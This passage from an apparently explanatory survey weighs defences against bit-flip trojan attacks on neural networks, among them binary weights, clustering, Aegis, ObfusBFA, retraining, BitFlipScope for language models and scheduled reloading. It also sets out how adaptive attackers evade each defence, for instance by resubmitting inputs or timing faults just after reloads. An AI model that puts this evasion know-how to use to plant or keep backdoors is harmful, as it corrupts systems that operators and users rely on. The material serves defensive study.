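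Tol and colleagues found that binary networks were an effective defence against Don't Knock, because that attack flips at most one bit per memory page. A page holds 4,096 8-bit weights or 32,768 binary weights, so a binary network fills an eighth as many pages and allows an eighth as many flips. They report that 65 flips were not enough to plant the trojan. ROBBIN can flip several bits on one page, so this limit would not restrict it in the same way. Low precision alone is not a protection either, since Li and colleagues needed only one flip for their trojans in quantised networks.

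### Limits on weights and activations

He and colleagues also proposed a milder method, weight clustering. *ZeBRA* (2021) explains that many attacks turn a small weight into a large one by flipping its top bit. Clustering adds a penalty during training that gathers each layer's weights into one positive and one negative group, leaving few small weights to exploit. If a typical 8-bit weight is 64, flipping its top bit gives −64, which has the same magnitude.

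Bai et al. found that clustering raised the number of flips for every attack they tested, and that TBT succeeded only 52.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 92.16% to 91.01%. They found that widening the network helped less. But *T-BFA* overcame clustering with about twice as many flips, and Tol and colleagues report that clustering did not protect a ResNet-32 from their attack.

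The program that runs the model can also cap weights and feature values. In the worked example of OneFlip, the one-bit attack, the altered weight is 1.5 and the trigger raises its feature to 10, so the target's score is 15, which exceeds the rival's 12. Capping the weight at 1 lowers the target's score to 10, and capping the feature at 5 instead lowers it to 7.5, so either cap stops the attack in this example. Both caps have to be above the values that the model needs for ordinary inputs, or clean accuracy suffers.

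*Aegis* mentions an earlier defence of this kind, in which Zhan and colleagues modified the ReLU units to tolerate faulty weights. It rates this defence as less effective than binary weights. The OneFlip paper tests neither limit. An attacker who knows the limits could spread the effect over several features or weights. DeepVenom's adaptive attacker did something similar, using about three times as many flips.

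### Random exits

The Aegis defence attaches small classifiers to the network's inner layers, so that the network can answer before an input reaches the final layer. For each input, Aegis picks a few of these classifiers at random (three in the CIFAR-10 networks) and uses the answer from the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold (95% in those networks). If none does, it uses the answer from the deepest one picked.

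A trojan in the last layer affects only inputs that reach that layer. In a network with 15 exits, three exits drawn at random include the last one 20% of the time, and even then some inputs will leave earlier. Changes in earlier layers are harder to avoid because they affect every exit that follows. The researchers therefore train the added classifiers partly on the outputs of a copy of the network damaged by flipping the bits with the largest gradients.

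The Aegis paper tests its defence against triggered trojans made with at most 50 bit flips. The adaptive attacker in these tests knows the defence and includes all the model's exits when choosing which bits to flip.

| Attack | Images and network | Success without defence | Success with Aegis | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 70.7% | 19.9% | 31.1% |
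| TBT | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 71.1% | 36.0% | 58.1% |
| ProFlip | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 96.9% | 19.8% | 38.4% |
| ProFlip | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.2% | 28.9% | 43.6% |

Against Aegis, ordinary ProFlip succeeded only 58.3% of the time on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, even with 500 bit flips. An adaptive attack that changed only the first three layers did about as well as the other adaptive attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 28 points. The researchers also planted a TBT trojan by flipping ten bits in real memory. It succeeded 77.8% of the time on the undefended network and 2.0% of the time with Aegis, although they had planned the flips for the undefended network.

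These rates describe a single attempt. Because the program draws new exits each time, an attacker may be able to resubmit the same picture until the trojan works. If every attempt had an independent 38.4% chance of success, five attempts would give about a 91% chance of at least one success. A service that uses Aegis should therefore limit repeated submissions.

Aegis lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. It increased the size of the VGG-16 model from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes and that of ResNet-32 from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. Because of its early exits, the average calculation on two small computers took 46% to 59% as long as before.

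*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), an independent student project at the University of Toronto, gives some reason for caution about the defence. On simple images of handwritten digits, the early classifiers were often confident enough to answer, so the exits were no longer evenly spread and an attacker could concentrate on the layers that matter most.

Saragih and colleagues also replaced the training on damaged copies with ordinary data augmentation (training on rotated, blurred or partly erased pictures). ProFlip then succeeded 10.6% to 12.7% of the time, compared with 13.4% to 22.4% for the original training. With ten classes, chance alone gives about 10%, so most of these differences are small. They did not use the adaptive version of ProFlip.

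### Moving the weights in memory

Yan and colleagues designed ObfusBFA to make planned bit flips miss their targets. When the model loads, the program inserts a random number of dummy neurons, whose weights are all zero, and dummy layers, which pass their input on unchanged. This moves the real weights to different positions without changing the model's answers, so an attacker who targets a weight's old position will usually flip an unimportant bit.

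In tests on five image networks, TBT's success rate fell from 77–100% to 0–8.1%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, and the calculation took 6.6% longer on a ResNet-20.

In the adaptive test, the attacker flipped every bit up to 11 positions on either side of the old address, and TBT still succeeded at most 8.2% of the time, about as often as without the extra flips. This was a weak test, because a dummy layer for 512 features contains 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, so a weight could move much further than 11 positions. A more capable attacker would try to find out the new layout. Yan and colleagues suggest changing the layout every ten minutes, which they say takes a few seconds.

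ObfusBFA cannot help if the attacker alters the file before the model loads. It preserves whatever the weights compute, including a trojan.

| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | Results against triggered trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | 1.3 to 11.2 points | TBT needed 50 flips instead of 206 |
| *RA-BNN* | 1.2 to 6.3 points | TBT's success fell in five of eight tests and rose in three |
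| Weight clustering | 1.2 points in one network | TBT fell to 52.3%; Don't Knock still worked |
| *Aegis* | 0.3 to 2.0 points | TBT fell to 10–36%, adaptive TBT reached 27–58% |
| ObfusBFA | at most 0.02 points | TBT fell to 0–8.1% |

### Does retraining disrupt a prepared attack?

Even a short retraining changes the weights an attacker has prepared to alter. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues trained each of their four main OneFlip networks for five more epochs, or passes through the training data, and then tried all their prepared combinations of weight and trigger. The attacker could flip the original bit or one of the six neighbouring bits in the same weight's exponent.

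| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Average success | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 86.49% | 13.29% | 99.88% |
| Traffic signs | 90.85% | 90.84% | 5.23% | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 75.27% | 1.40% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 81.07% | 79.63% | 2.15% | 98.89% |

The average estimates how well an attacker would do by picking a combination at random. The maximum is the result for the best combination, which the researchers could identify only because they had tested them all. On CIFAR-10, the average was 13.29%, so few combinations could have worked well. If the failures all scored 10%, which is about chance, and the rest scored 100%, only about one combination in 27 would work.

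An attacker who obtains the retrained weights can test every combination on a copy and pick a good one. Without them, the attacker has to search on the live model, where each failed attempt leaves another altered weight behind and the repeated queries may attract attention.

The attacker may still be able to make a good guess about which bit to flip after the model is retrained. Li and colleagues found that the triggers continued to raise their features after retraining, so the attacker mainly needs the chosen bit to still have the right effect. A weight of 0.75 keeps the same exponent as long as it stays between 0.5 and 1, and a short retraining may not move it out of that range. The attacker could also retrain several copies of the model and keep the combinations of bit and trigger that work on all of them. The OneFlip paper tests neither strategy.

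It's also unclear how much of the low average is due to retraining. The average hardly changed between the first epoch (13.31%) and the fifth, and the paper gives no matching figure for the original network. Most single flips of the neighbouring bits make the weight smaller, so many of these attempts might have failed even without retraining. Retraining helps mainly if the operator keeps the new weights secret, and five epochs do not make the model itself resistant.

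### Switching off the damaged part

If a check identifies a suspicious weight, the program can set it to zero. In the OneFlip example, this would lower the target's score on an ordinary picture by 0.075 and remove the trojan's effect. Karamat and colleagues describe a method for vision transformers that replaces the lowest bit of every weight with a parity bit, chosen so that each weight contains an even number of 1s. A single flip makes that number odd, and the program then sets the weight to zero. The check misses two flips in the same weight because they leave the number even, and an attacker who can write to memory can store a weight with correct parity.

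Large language models have too many weights for an operator to inspect them one by one without some idea of where the fault is. Karamat and colleagues built BitFlipScope to find it, even without a clean copy. These models consist of a series of blocks, and each block adds its result F to the values h it receives. BitFlipScope multiplies this contribution by a factor α:

h_next = h + α · F(h).

It tries values of α from 0.6 to 1.4 for one block at a time and measures how much the model's error on test questions changes. If one block has a much larger effect than the others, it probably contains the fault, and setting its α to zero removes its contribution. On a test of general knowledge, a single flip lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the faulty block raised it to 51%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

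Those flips nearly destroyed the models, which made the faulty block easy to find. A trojan that barely affects ordinary answers would probably not stand out. Removing a whole block also lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points, a far larger drop than most trojans cause.

If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs the same text through the clean and altered models and looks for the first block where their internal values differ. It then compares hashes within that block and examines only the weights whose hashes do not match. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy in every test. A trojan might cause no visible difference on ordinary text, but an investigator who has saved a triggered input could run that input instead. Comparing hashes of all the weights would find the change without a trigger.

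### Reloading on a schedule

An operator with a trusted copy can remove any memory fault by reloading the model, without knowing whether or where one has occurred. If the operator reloads every T hours and a fault occurs t hours after the last reload, it lasts T − t hours. For a fault at a random time, the average is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2.

If the weights are reloaded every 24 hours, a random fault lasts 12 hours on average and 24 at most. But an attacker who knows the schedule can alter the weights just after a reload, and the trojan will then last almost the full 24 hours.

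Reloading also helps less if the attacker can repeat the fault. If the operator reloads the weights every T hours and the attacker needs r hours to repeat the fault after each reload, the trojan is active for a fraction (T − r)/T of the time. With hourly reloads and an attacker who needs ten minutes, that is 83%. To keep the trojan out completely, the operator would have to reload more often than every ten minutes or remove the attacker's program from the machine. The operator's program must also verify the weights as it loads them, in case the attacker has altered the file.

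### What the protection costs

Reloading the weights when a check finds a change is usually more efficient than reloading on a fixed schedule. If the operator checks all the weights every minute and stops the service when a check fails, a random fault lasts about 30 seconds on average. Scheduled reloads would have to run every minute to match this, but loading a very large model can take longer than that. By the earlier estimate, a full check every minute takes less than 0.1% of reading time on fast hardware. Karamat and colleagues point out that stored copies can be damaged too, so the operator should check those regularly.

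Detecting altered weights and reloading the model also leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Using binary weights requires retraining the whole model. Aegis requires training data and new classifiers, which trained 3 to 8 times as fast as the original model. ObfusBFA needs no training, but it adds 6.6% to running time, more than many checks add.

Sturdier designs such as Aegis and ObfusBFA are most useful where a single wrong answer does serious harm and there is no time to run a check before each response. They could lower the chance that a trojan works before the next check detects it.
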